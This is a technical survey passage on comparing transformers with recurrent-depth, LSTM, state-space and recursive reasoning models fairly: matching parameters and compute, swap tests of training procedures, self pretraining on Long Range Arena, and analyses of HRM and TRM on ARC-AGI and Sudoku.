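| Operations per test item | Arithmetic needed for one answer | How much of it can run in parallel |
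| Sequential steps | The longest chain of steps in which each needs the previous result | The work done in each step |
| Memory carried at test time | Numbers the model keeps from earlier tokens | The cost of computing them |
| Wall-clock time | Hours on stated hardware | The quality of the code |
| Training examples | Sequences processed, including repeats | The arithmetic spent on each |

Suppose two transformers and an LSTM each read 1,000 tokens. Both transformers have width 256, so each token's vector has 256 numbers. An LSTM whose input is as wide as its state has about $8h^2$ weights at width $h$, so it needs a width of 1,086 to match the standard transformer's parameter count. These counts leave out embeddings and the compute used to compare tokens in attention.

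| | Standard transformer, 12 layers | Recurrent-depth transformer, one block applied 12 times | LSTM, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9.4 million | 0.8 million | 9.4 million |
| Operations per token | 18.9 million | 18.9 million | 18.9 million |
| Sequential steps | 12 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Numbers kept in memory | 6.1 million | 6.1 million | 2,172 |

The models differ so much in the memory row because a causal transformer caches two vectors per token in every layer so that later tokens can attend to them. Even with equal parameter and operation counts, the transformer has about 2,800 times as much memory, and the LSTM takes 83 times as many sequential steps. Testing on longer sequences widens both gaps. At 4,000 tokens, the cache would be four times as large, while the LSTM would still keep 2,172 numbers. If the transformer wins at copying or the LSTM wins at state tracking, these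 gaps are a more likely cause than model size.

### The counting rules and where they fail

The usual estimate for one transformer block of width $d$ is $12d^2$ parameters. Attention has four $d \times d$ matrices, and the feed-forward network has two matrices of $4d^2$ weights each, one to expand each vector to width $4d$ and one to return it to width $d$. For each token, a forward pass uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition, or $2N$ operations for $N$ weights. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, takes about twice as many operations. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations.

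Weight sharing breaks this rule, because a shared weight does its work several times per token. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, split the parameters into those the model uses once and those it uses in each of $r$ loops, so the training cost becomes

$$6\,(N_{\text{once}} + r\,N_{\text{rec}})\,D$$

The plain rule underestimates training compute by a factor of 12 for a model that applies its only block 12 times. The factor of 6 can also change, because some looped models skip the backward pass for their early loops. In Schwethelm and colleagues' setup, this cuts training operations per token by roughly 30%.

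Long sequences add compute that the rule leaves out. Comparing one token with $T$ others and averaging their vectors takes about $4dT$ operations per layer, compared with $24d^2$ for the weights. The two are equal at $T = 6d$, which is only 384 tokens for a model of width 64, so a benchmark that tests such a model on 500-bit strings is already past that point. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformer language models with the xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM whose compute grows only linearly with length. As sequences get longer, attention takes a growing share of the transformer's compute, and the best transformer size for a fixed compute budget drops significantly, while the best xLSTM size drops only mildly. Two models that use the same compute at one length can therefore use different amounts at another.

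In small models, the embeddings can have more parameters than the rest of the model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens at width 64 needs about 2 million embedding parameters, while a block has 49,152. Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, but an output layer of the same size takes $2dV$ operations per token, where $d$ is the width and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Papers should therefore report parameters both with and without embeddings, and count the output layer's operations separately.

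### Why no single match is neutral

Weight sharing reduces a model's parameter count but not its compute. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, illustrate this with the universal transformer, an early recurrent-depth design that looks efficient when they plot quality against parameters but not against operations. Sharing doesn't save much memory in training either, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every loop.

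In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes on the same text. Their results show how the best-performing architecture can change. Their standard transformer used a relative positional encoding.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per forward pass (relative) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, Base | 223 million | 11.4 | 1.75 |
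| Universal transformer, Large | 283 million | 27.6 | 1.67 |
| Standard transformer, Large | 738 million | 34.3 | 1.61 |

Interpolating between the two standard transformers on a logarithmic scale gives a loss of about 1.72 for a standard transformer with 283 million parameters, so the universal transformer has the lower loss at equal parameters. At equal operations, the same method gives the standard transformer a loss of about 1.64, which is lower than the universal transformer's. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could therefore favor either model, depending on which comparison it chose.

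Matching on compute can also be unfair to the baseline. If the new design saves compute by shortening the sequence, for example, the experimenter has to shrink the baseline to match. Dehghani and colleagues found that the paper introducing Perceiver IO, which shortens the sequence, compared a model with 425 million parameters and 40 layers to a baseline shrunk to 20 million parameters and 6 layers. A baseline that small may lose because it lacks capacity. Dehghani and colleagues consider parameter count the most misleading single measure, and recommend plotting quality against every available measure of resource use.

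### One recurrent block against seven layers

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) matches models more carefully than most studies, and it shows that even a careful match can leave questions open. In its task, five entities each hold a ball of a different color, and pairs then swap balls. The model must give the final color for all five. Training examples have 2 to 10 swaps, and the OOD tests have 11 to 19, 20 to 40 and 40 to 80. The model receives training signals only for its final answer.

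The recurrent-depth model applies one block $K$ times and adds the input again before each pass. Jung and colleagues set $K$ to the number of swaps in the example. They compared it with a seven-layer standard transformer of the same width, and neither model had a positional encoding. Both models scored 100% exact match in distribution. On 11 to 19 swaps, the recurrent model scored 90.6% and the standard transformer scored 28.1%. On 20 to 40 swaps, the scores were 4.6% and 0% respectively, and both were close to zero on longer sequences.

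The input format and positional encoding changed the recurrent model's results just as drastically. An "atomic" input uses one token for each starting assignment or swap, while a "template" input spells each one out in several tokens. The table shows exact-match scores for the one-block recurrent model.

| Input | Positional encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
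| Template | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Template | Absolute sinusoidal | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Atomic | None | 100.0% | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Atomic | Absolute sinusoidal | 100.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The recurrent model with absolute encoding scores 18.0%, below the standard transformer's 28.1% without it. The choice of encoding therefore affects the result more here than the choice of architecture, and an experimenter who used absolute encoding only in the recurrent model would have concluded that recurrence hurts performance.

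Jung and colleagues also tried a periodic encoding, which reuses the same position codes every few swaps. In a recurrent model with six blocks, a period of two raised mean accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 19.3% to 27.3%. Three seeds are too few to establish that gain. The seeds scored 29.4%, 17.8% and 10.8% without an encoding, and 23.6%, 35.2% and 23.0% with the periodic one.

### What the match controls for

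The main comparison rules out size as an explanation. The recurrent model has 240,005 parameters, while the seven-layer transformer has about 1.4 million, judging by the parameter counts of the recurrent model's larger versions.

Training compute is also close. The recurrent model averages 41.8 million forward operations per example, and the standard one averages 44.8 million. The recurrent model applies its block an average of six times in training, but it uses slightly more compute than a six-layer transformer because longer examples have both more tokens and more iterations.

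At test time, the two models no longer use the same amount of compute. The recurrent model makes 15 block applications on an example with 15 swaps and 40 on one with 40 swaps, while the standard transformer makes 7 in both cases. At 40 swaps, the recurrent model therefore needs nearly six times as much computation and as many sequential steps. Even in training, it makes 10 block applications on the longest examples, compared with the standard transformer's 7.

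Whether this is unfair depends on the claim. Running longer on longer inputs is the purpose of a recurrent-depth design, so the result is good evidence that the complete system generalizes better. It is weaker evidence that sharing weights biases training toward a more general rule, because a fixed number of layers may be too few for 40 successive updates regardless of that bias. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train and test the recurrent model with seven iterations on every input.

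Jung and colleagues' follow-up shows how much test compute can matter. They varied only the number of test-time iterations in one trained two-block recurrent model. Exact match on 20 to 40 swaps rose from 20.0% to 29.4% with 25% more iterations than swaps, then fell to 24.4% with three times as many. They ran this test on a single seed and did not use it to choose their main results.

The mismatch is larger in their scaling comparison, where the models also differ in training compute. The parameter counts for the standard transformers below are again inferred from those of the recurrent models.

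| Model | Parameters | Block applications in training (average) | Block applications at 40 swaps | Exact match, 11–19 swaps | Exact match, 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 1 block, width 128 | 0.24 million | 6 | 40 | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Standard, 7 layers, width 128 | 1.4 million | 7 | 7 | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Recurrent, 6 blocks, width 128 | 1.2 million | 36 | 240 | 97.5% | 19.3% |
| Recurrent, 4 blocks, width 256 | 3.3 million | 24 | 160 | 99.4% | 35.1% |
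| Standard, 12 layers, width 256 | 9.6 million | 12 | 12 | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The 12-layer transformer that Jung and colleagues call "substantially larger" than the four-block recurrent model is larger only in parameters. In training, the recurrent model applies twice as many blocks and does slightly more than twice the arithmetic once the longer inputs are weighted by their length. Training took an estimated 2 GPU-hours for the recurrent model and about 1 for the transformer. A standard transformer would need about 26 layers to match the recurrent model's training compute. The recurrent model's 35.1% against the transformer's 0% therefore can't show that recurrence uses added capacity better, since the recurrent model also got more compute.

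The six-block recurrent model and the seven-layer transformer have roughly the same number of parameters, though Jung and colleagues don't emphasize this comparison. The recurrent model again scores higher, 97.5% to 28.1%, but it uses more than five times the training compute. The recurrent design therefore does better both when parameters are similar and when training compute is similar, but no pair of models matches on both, and none matches on test compute.

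Tuning remains a weakness. Every model used a learning rate of 0.0003, a batch size of 128 and 100,000 steps, and Jung and colleagues report no hyperparameter search for each architecture. It isn't clear which model this favored. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary looped language model trained at a learning rate of 0.0002 but diverged at 0.0004, so a shared rate can also hurt the recurrent model. Seed noise is a less serious concern for the main result, because the recurrent model's standard deviation on 11 to 19 swaps was 2.7 points, against a gap of 62 points.

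### Recurrent depth at equal test compute

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that closes the test-time gap. The models learn facts about artificial entities, analogous to "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon" and "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono", and must answer questions that chain them, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Some facts appear in training only on their own, and the OOD test chains two of those.

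A recurrent model that applied four layers twice learned to answer such questions, but a standard transformer with eight layers never scored above zero, however long it trained. Both used absolute positional encodings, and both used the same compute per token and the same number of sequential steps, in training and at test. The standard transformer had twice as many block parameters, so a lack of parameters or compute doesn't explain its failure.

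Kohli and colleagues examined the models' internals to explain the result. On the OOD questions, the standard transformer didn't identify the intermediate entity until about its seventh layer, too late to look up the next fact. The recurrent model runs the same weights again, so a fact learned once is available in both passes. This analysis is better evidence for weight sharing itself than the swap experiment, although it comes from one family of tasks and one learning rate.

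Their experiment on longer chains had a different result. The models had no positional encoding, and standard transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers had the same compute as recurrent ones that applied four layers two, four and six times. The standard models could only learn shorter chains than the recurrent ones, and they did not generalize to longer chains. But the recurrent models also did poorly on chains longer than those in training when they ran for their usual number of iterations. They improved only with extra iterations at test time, and only if they had trained with more than four. On longer chains, then, the recurrent models' advantage is that they can use extra compute at test time, which a standard transformer's design does not allow.

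The number of training examples can also differ between models unintentionally. Kohli and colleagues added chains of the next length only after a model reached 95% on the current length, so better models trained on harder data. Under this schedule, a model with six training iterations generalized to chains of 17 facts and one with eight iterations to 24. When both trained on chains of up to 12, they reached 14 and 19, so part of each model's range under the original schedule had come from its training data.

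Too many extra iterations made the predictions worse, so choosing the number that scores best on the test set would be selecting on the test set. Jung and colleagues avoided this by setting it to the number of swaps, but that requires knowing how hard each input is, which Kohli and colleagues consider unrealistic. They tried stopping the model once its output barely changes between iterations and is also confident, which requires neither labels nor known difficulty.

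*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) let the baseline transformers use more compute on larger problems by training them to write out intermediate steps. The task was arithmetic on networks of up to 32 variables in training and 128 in the test. The baselines' accuracy still fell rapidly beyond the training sizes. The recurrent model, which ran more iterations on larger networks, perfectly solved problems several times larger than those in training. However, it also had supervised intermediate states, a discrete internal code and an error-correction mechanism, so the gain can't be credited to recurrence alone. Compute also differed in the comparison of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model with a transformer of similar size.

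### Curves over several sizes

Comparing a single matched pair of models tests each architecture at only one size, and the ranking may differ at other sizes. In Tay and colleagues' results, the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, scored slightly higher than the standard transformer on SuperGLUE at the two smallest sizes (57.1 vs. 56.9 and 66.2 vs. 65.3). It scored lower at the next size (70.5 vs. 74.0) and at the larger ones.

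Training each architecture at several sizes shows how quality changes with scale, and the same runs can be plotted against operations or parameters. Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each architecture's results and compared the slopes. The standard transformer improved faster than the universal transformer as operations increased (slopes of 0.54 and 0.50), but more slowly as parameters increased (0.47 and 0.56). They used one training recipe throughout, so some of these differences may come from tuning.

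Schwethelm and colleagues applied the idea to recurrent depth with better controls. They trained 116 language models with rotary positional encoding at six compute budgets. Every model made 20 layer applications per token. The middle 16 came from 16 separate layers, 8 layers looped twice, 4 looped four times, or 2 looped eight times. Looping cut the parameter count to as little as 31% of the standard model's but left compute almost unchanged. They also searched over learning rates and batch sizes and found that nearly the same settings suited all four designs.

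They then fitted one formula for the loss $L$ to all the runs:

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\varphi$ measures how much looping a block helps compared with adding separate blocks. At $\varphi = 1$, looping a block $r$ times is as good as having $r$ separate blocks, and at $\varphi = 0$ the extra loops add nothing. The fit gave 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Looping a block four times is therefore as good as having about $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ separate blocks, but takes as much compute as four. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops is estimated to perform like a standard model with 580 million parameters, but to take as much compute to train as one with a billion.

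Prairie and colleagues seem to contradict this. At fixed parameters and training compute, their looped models reached a lower loss than models without loops. On Core, a collection of language benchmarks, the 140-million-parameter model without loops was slightly ahead at the smallest budget (7.9 to 7.6), while the looped one led at the largest (16.2 to 15.0). The studies differ mainly in that Schwethelm and colleagues let the standard model use its compute for more parameters. Prairie and colleagues fixed the parameter count, so their model without loops could use extra compute only to train on more data, which helps less and less. Looping is therefore a good use of compute when memory limits a model's size, but otherwise a poor substitute for separate layers.

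The same distinction applies to Prairie and colleagues' main result. Their looped model with 770 million parameters scores 25.1 on Core, nearly matching the 25.5 of a standard model with 1.3 billion. But the looped model runs the middle third of its layers eight times, so it uses about 3.3 times as much compute per token as a standard model of its size, and about twice as much as the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

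*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) extends these formulas to looped models with experts, which are sub-networks of which only a few run for each token. Experts add parameters without adding much compute, the opposite of looping. The paper's law combines model size, data, number of loops and the share of experts in use, and includes the earlier laws for models without loops as special cases. Experimenters can use such a law to estimate how two designs would compare when matched on parameters or compute, even if nobody has trained them at that setting.

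These curves all describe language modeling, mostly in distribution, and may not hold for OOD accuracy. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences between their models on mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, so a worse loss doesn't imply worse reasoning. The effect of extra loops at test time also differs by task. Prairie and colleagues' language models stopped improving near the number of loops used in training, while Kohli and colleagues' models needed more loops than in training to solve longer chains.

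OOD accuracy also changes less regularly with model size than loss does. In the swap task, a recurrent model with four blocks of width 128 and 0.8 million parameters scored 23.1% on 20 to 40 swaps, but one with a single block of width 512 and 3.7 million parameters scored 15.1%. Experimenters should therefore vary depth and width separately and not extrapolate a curve beyond the sizes they trained.

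Four or five sizes per architecture, each tuned separately, would be enough to draw useful curves for an OOD benchmark. The experimenter can plot the selected models' OOD accuracy against parameters, training operations and operations per test item without further training. A recurrent-depth model should also have a plot of accuracy against test-time iterations. If the rival's curve lies above the transformer's on every plot, neither size nor compute explains its advantage. If it lies above only on the parameter plot, the design saves memory, but a standard transformer with the same compute would generalize as well or better.

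## Separating the architecture from the way it is trained

A new architecture usually comes with its own training procedure. Its designers choose the training data and how to augment it, the loss, the optimizer, how far to propagate gradients back through the network, and how to combine several predictions into one answer. They then compare the whole system with a transformer trained in an older way. Even if the two models match in parameters and compute, a gain could come from any part of the new procedure rather than from the architecture.

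### The swap test

A swap test trains both architectures under both procedures. Write $a(X, \pi)$ for the OOD accuracy of architecture $X$ under procedure $\pi$. Let $A$ be the standard transformer, $B$ the rival, and $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ the procedures that normally go with them. Papers tend to report only the gap between the two complete systems, which splits into two parts:

$$a(B,\pi_B)-a(A,\pi_A)=\big[a(B,\pi_B)-a(A,\pi_B)\big]+\big[a(A,\pi_B)-a(A,\pi_A)\big]$$

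The left bracket is the effect of the architecture under the rival's procedure, and the right bracket is the effect of that procedure on the transformer. Separating them requires running a standard transformer through the rival's full pipeline. Running the rival through the transformer's pipeline also gives $a(B,\pi_A)$, from which we can calculate the effect of the architecture under ordinary training, $a(B,\pi_A)-a(A,\pi_A)$. If the two estimates of the architecture's effect agree, that amount can be attributed to the architecture. If they differ, architecture and procedure interact, and anyone making a claim about the architecture has to specify the procedure.

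The swap of training recipes has to include everything, even the augmentation and the voting at test time, and each of the four combinations of architecture and recipe needs its own tuning. Some parts can't be swapped. For example, a rule about how many recurrent steps receive gradients can't be applied to a model without recurrence. The experimenter can instead vary that rule within the recurrent model and measure how much of its advantage remains.

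### Self pretraining on Long Range Arena

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, ran something close to a full swap test on Long Range Arena. Its six classification tasks have inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, including nested list operations, movie reviews read character by character, and images flattened into sequences of pixels. In some of the image tasks, the model must decide whether a path connects two points. Training and test data come from the same distribution, so the results bear on claims about architectural bias, and only indirectly on robustness to distribution shift.

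State-space models earned part of their reputation on this benchmark. S4, an early state-space model, averaged 86.09%, compared with a published 53.66% for the transformer. Both figures came from models trained from scratch, meaning from random weights and on the labels alone. Amos and colleagues added self pretraining, which uses no extra data. The model first learns to predict tokens of the task's own training inputs and then trains on the task. For example, they hid half of an image's pixels, trained the model to fill them in, and then trained the same weights to classify the image.

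| Model | From scratch | With self pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original configurations | 53.66 | 81.34 (hidden tokens), 81.81 (next token) |
| Transformer, larger for some tasks, rotary encoding | 74.28 | 86.21 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.75 |

The lower two rows form a swap test. S4 leads by 11.8 points with training from scratch but by only 0.5 with self pretraining, so almost all of its advantage in this comparison depended on training from scratch.

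The top row is weaker evidence for self pretraining than it looks. Its 53.66 comes from the benchmark's original study, while Amos and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes and changed how the model combines its outputs into one prediction. On the list and review tasks, the rotary transformer, which has the same depth and width as the original, scored 47.9% and 79.1% without pretraining, against the published 36.4% and 64.3%. Self pretraining took the original configurations to 59.8% and 89.3%. A better positional encoding and better training alone therefore gave about half of the improvement on these tasks.

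Self pretraining also uses compute, so Amos and colleagues repeated two tasks with the total number of passes through the data fixed at 150 for images and 30 for reviews. When the rotary transformer used a fifth of those passes for self pretraining, its accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.5% on images and from 79.1% to 90.2% on reviews. S4's accuracy rose two points on reviews and fell slightly on images. Extra compute therefore doesn't explain the transformer's gain, at least on these tasks.

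In most of the runs from scratch, training accuracy was almost perfect while validation accuracy had stopped improving, so the models had found a solution that generalized poorly. On the longest path-tracing task, however, the transformer trained from scratch never got past 52% even on its training data, where guessing scores 50%. When the same two days of computing were split between self pretraining and training on the labels, it reached at least 78%. Self pretraining can therefore help a model find a solution at all, as well as affect which solution it finds.

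S4 kept some advantages. When both models were self-pretrained, it still led by 3 points on images and 4 on the longest path-tracing task both could process, although the transformer led on the long-text tasks and on lists. On recordings of spoken commands, 16,000 samples long, S4 led by 5 points when both models could process the input in both directions and by 9 when they could process it only forward. S4 could also process a path-tracing task of 65,536 tokens, which required too much computation for the transformer, and self pretraining raised its score there from 67.8% to 87.1%. Its advantage was also larger in small models. With 100,000 parameters and self pretraining, S4 scored 83.5% on images and the transformer 74.4%, but with 10 million parameters the gap was only about 2 points.

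Amos and colleagues then tested how much of S4's design remained useful. S4 restricts the form of its recurrence and starts from weights that make its memory decay slowly. They compared it with a plain linear recurrence that had random initial weights. On four of the tasks, the plain version averaged 55.0% when trained from scratch, against 82.9% for S4. With self pretraining, the averages were 80.5% and 84.5% respectively, so the plain version could learn most of what S4's designers had built in by hand from unlabeled inputs.

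### What pretraining leaves in place

If a model can learn its biases from data, pretraining on enough text might remove the differences between architectures. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such pretraining removes the transformer's limits on length generalization.

They used retrieval and copying tasks in closely matched pairs. For example, a model reads "a 4 b 7 a 9 b 2" and then the query "a". In one task it must return the symbol after the first "a", which is 4, and in the other the symbol after the last "a", which is 9. Theory predicts that transformers with absolute or no positional encoding generalize to longer strings on the first-occurrence task but not on the last-occurrence one. One intuition is that when a causal model reads a token, it can tell whether this is the token's first occurrence but not whether it is the last, because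 another may follow. Similarly, the theory predicts that copying generalizes to longer strings when all the tokens in a string are different, but not when they can repeat.

Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and absolute positional encoding on strings of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on lengths 101 to 200. They randomly shifted the position numbers during training so that the model was trained on all 200 positions, and they counted only runs whose training loss reached zero. The fine-tuned model kept 100% accuracy on every task that should generalize according to the theory, and lost accuracy on all the others.

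Pretraining did change other things. Larger models from the Llama and Qwen families were consistently better at returning the symbol to the right of a query than the one to its left, though the two tasks are equally hard under the theory. Fine-tuning GPT-2 largely removed the difference. The larger models also copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly up to 50 tokens, although the theory predicts failure at longer lengths. On meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, almost all their copying errors began at tokens with more than one continuation elsewhere in the paragraph, which is where the theory predicts errors.

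These findings are compatible with those of Amos and colleagues because the two studies test different things. On Long Range Arena, the test inputs resemble the training inputs, so a model only needs a good solution for lengths it has seen, and pretraining can make such a solution easier to find. Length generalization also requires the solution to work on longer strings. Pretraining doesn't seem to produce a solution that does so when ordinary training of the same architecture wouldn't favor one.

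*Born a Transformer* supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, though. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a single model, and their formal results cover only transformers with absolute positional encodings or no positional encoding. They report that small experiments with rotary encoding agree with the theory. But some transformers with relative encodings passed the last-occurrence task in Altabaa and colleagues' tests, although the pass mark was 90%, not 100%. Some of the transformer's apparent limits may therefore come from its positional encoding.

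### Choosing a starting point for training

The two studies suggest different starting points for different claims. If the claim is about which rule an architecture learns from a given dataset, both models should train from scratch, which also avoids contamination. This suits synthetic tasks such as parity. Self pretraining could hardly help there anyway. In a string of independent random bits, no model can predict a hidden bit better than by guessing, so there is nothing about the task to learn. (The numbers in the list task are random too, and self pretraining still helped, perhaps because the brackets and operators follow a pattern.)

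Self pretraining is the better choice when labels are few and the inputs have structure of their own, as text, images and sound do. In that case, training only from scratch would favor the architecture whose built-in assumptions happen to substitute for what a model could have learned from unlabeled data. Self pretraining has to use only the training inputs, because pretraining on the longer or rearranged test inputs, even without their labels, would reveal the shift. Amos and colleagues suspect that training from scratch also understates how well models perform on algorithmic benchmarks such as the one by Delétang and colleagues, but they did not test this.

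A claim about pretrained models requires pretraining both architectures on the same corpus. But a corpus unrelated to the task is a poor substitute for self pretraining. Amos and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 70M, a small language model, on Long Range Arena and got 68.0%, compared with 62.8% when the same model started from random weights. Both scores are below the 74.3% of their rotary transformer trained from scratch. They attribute the lower scores to the change from word pieces to single characters and pixels, and to the difference between the corpus and the tasks.

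Where resources allow, a benchmark of natural data should report results for both architectures trained from scratch and with self pretraining. A lead under both conditions is much better evidence for an architecture than S4's 11.8-point lead was.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). They credited its results to a brain-inspired design with a slow recurrent module for planning and a fast one for detailed computation. Their main evidence came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids demonstrate an unknown rule, and the solver has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks, HRM solved 41% of the public evaluation tasks.

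*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports ARC Prize's own test of HRM on its benchmark. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, nine points lower than on the public tasks. ARC Prize considers this drop to be on the high side of normal, since the two sets had not been matched for difficulty, and says that an overfitted model could have fallen to 10% or less. With 100 tasks, the standard error is also nearly 5 points. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%.

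ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. HRM also used more compute, which ARC Prize notes may explain part of the gap. Because the transformer had no tuning and less compute, the gap is more likely to overstate the value of the hierarchy than to understate it.

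An outer loop that the original paper had barely documented contributed much more than the hierarchy. After producing an answer, the model feeds its state back in and produces a new one, for up to 16 passes, with a learned signal for when to stop. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. The loop mattered mainly in training. When both were limited to one pass at test time, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one.

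The ordinary transformer swapped in for HRM still runs inside the outer loop, which makes it a recurrent-depth transformer. ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles the universal transformer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that HRM's hierarchy adds little, but it compares recurrence with a standard transformer only in the runs with a single pass, where the two designs performed about equally.

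HRM's training data also affect what its score means. The model trains on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks and learns a separate embedding for each task in each rotated or recolored version. When it answers, it receives this embedding instead of the demonstrations, so it can only answer tasks whose embeddings it has trained. This isn't a leak, because the test grids stay out of training. But the distribution shift is smaller than the benchmark's description suggests, because the model has already trained on examples of each task's rule by test time. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the evaluation tasks alone, HRM still scored 31%, about three quarters of its score with the other tasks included.

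Augmentation was also important. HRM used 1,000 altered versions of each task, but ARC Prize found that 300 gave nearly the best score and that 30 came within 4% of it.

In the response that ARC Prize reports, the HRM team said that letting the model read the demonstrations directly, instead of using task embeddings, would take complex engineering. The team also said that direct reading had worked well in earlier versions on larger ARC-like datasets, but that embeddings had done significantly better on ARC's small one. ARC Prize did not check this. It would be a reasonable defense of the embeddings, but it doesn't change the result of the transformer swap.

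### Recursion without the hierarchy

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) removed the hierarchy. It introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one small network for both of HRM's roles. With 7 million parameters, TRM reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. After training on 1,000 difficult Sudoku puzzles, it solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM.

The Sudoku ablations suggest that most of that gain came from how gradients are computed. HRM computes them only through the last recurrent steps, and switching TRM to a one-step gradient was enough to lower its score to 56.5%, almost exactly HRM's. Architecture also mattered, though less. Restoring two separate networks lowered TRM's score by 5 points, to 82.4%, and in a separate test, adding self-attention lowered it by nearly 13 points.

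Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model: A Critical Supplementary Material*, also found that HRM did about as well on Sudoku when a single eight-layer fast module replaced its fast and slow modules. They raised HRM's score from 55% to over 90% by letting its learned stopping signal, which the released code had ignored at test time, end the computation. This contradicts ARC Prize's finding that refinement matters mostly in training. Ge and colleagues had no ARC results, so the disagreement may come from the difference in tasks.

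*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough analysis, and it includes a controlled OOD test, which ARC and Sudoku lack. In its arithmetic task, the model receives the numbers in an expression and its final value and must fill in the missing operators. Values range from 0 to 101 in training and from 102 to 201 in the OOD test. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained one recurrent model, with rotary positional encoding, eight times, changing only the number of recurrent cycles that received gradients. The cycles are nested, with two fast ones inside each of four slow ones.

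| Fast cycles with gradients | Slow cycles with gradients | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97.4% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 99.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 99.6% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 96.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 95.9% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 89.1% | 59.9% |

All eight models have the same architecture, parameters and test-time computation, yet their OOD accuracy ranges from 7.9% to 71.2%. An eight-layer transformer without recurrence scored 7.5%. Recurrence therefore appears to add anywhere from 0.4 to 63.7 percentage points on this task, depending on the gradient rule.

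Shakhvalieva and colleagues conclude that gradients should reach back an intermediate distance, but that is hard to establish with one seed per row and scores that jump from 8.8% to 65.5% between neighboring settings. Their headline comparison, 71.2% against 36.2% for TRM, also uses the setting that did best on the OOD test data. Selecting by ID accuracy would have led to the model that scored 8.8%, barely above the transformer without recurrence. They acknowledge that the comparison with that transformer isn't matched on compute either. At the full 16 passes, their model uses 96 times as much compute per answer.

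Their other experiments again found little value in the hierarchy. With equal parameters, separate modules were slightly better on Sudoku and Conway's Game of Life, shared ones were better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, and arithmetic showed almost no difference. The way batches were processed had a larger effect, though most papers would not mention it. On the Game of Life, a single batch of 8,192 examples gave 63.2% OOD accuracy, but adding up the gradients of four batches of 2,048 gave 37.7%. In principle the two should produce nearly the same update, so the gap may come from an implementation detail. Researchers running a swap test would mistake the effect of such a detail for an effect of the architecture if they did not carry it over.

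*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) compared TRM on ARC itself with VARC, a vision transformer from *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025). The published scores are 44.6% for TRM and 54.5% for VARC, but VARC had trained on about 400,000 additional generated examples, and TRM had trained on the demonstrations from all the evaluation tasks together. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck removed both advantages by pretraining each model on ARC's training tasks, or not at all, and then training a fresh copy on each evaluation task's demonstrations separately.

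At the best settings, VARC led TRM by 35.5% to 19.6% without pretraining, but only by 40.0% to 37.5% with it. More training on each evaluation task helped both models in every comparison, while using a larger number of altered versions of the task usually helped TRM and often hurt VARC. A comparison with a single shared training recipe could therefore have shown a large gap or almost none, depending on the recipe. Each figure is from one run, and VARC has 18 million parameters while TRM has 7 million, so Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck rightly decline to rank the two architectures.

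Training time is one reason such controls remain uncommon. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), which proposes another recurrent model, leaves a looped transformer out of its ARC comparison because training it would have taken about 97 days on eight GPUs, compared with five days for its own model.

### Small ARC models in 2026

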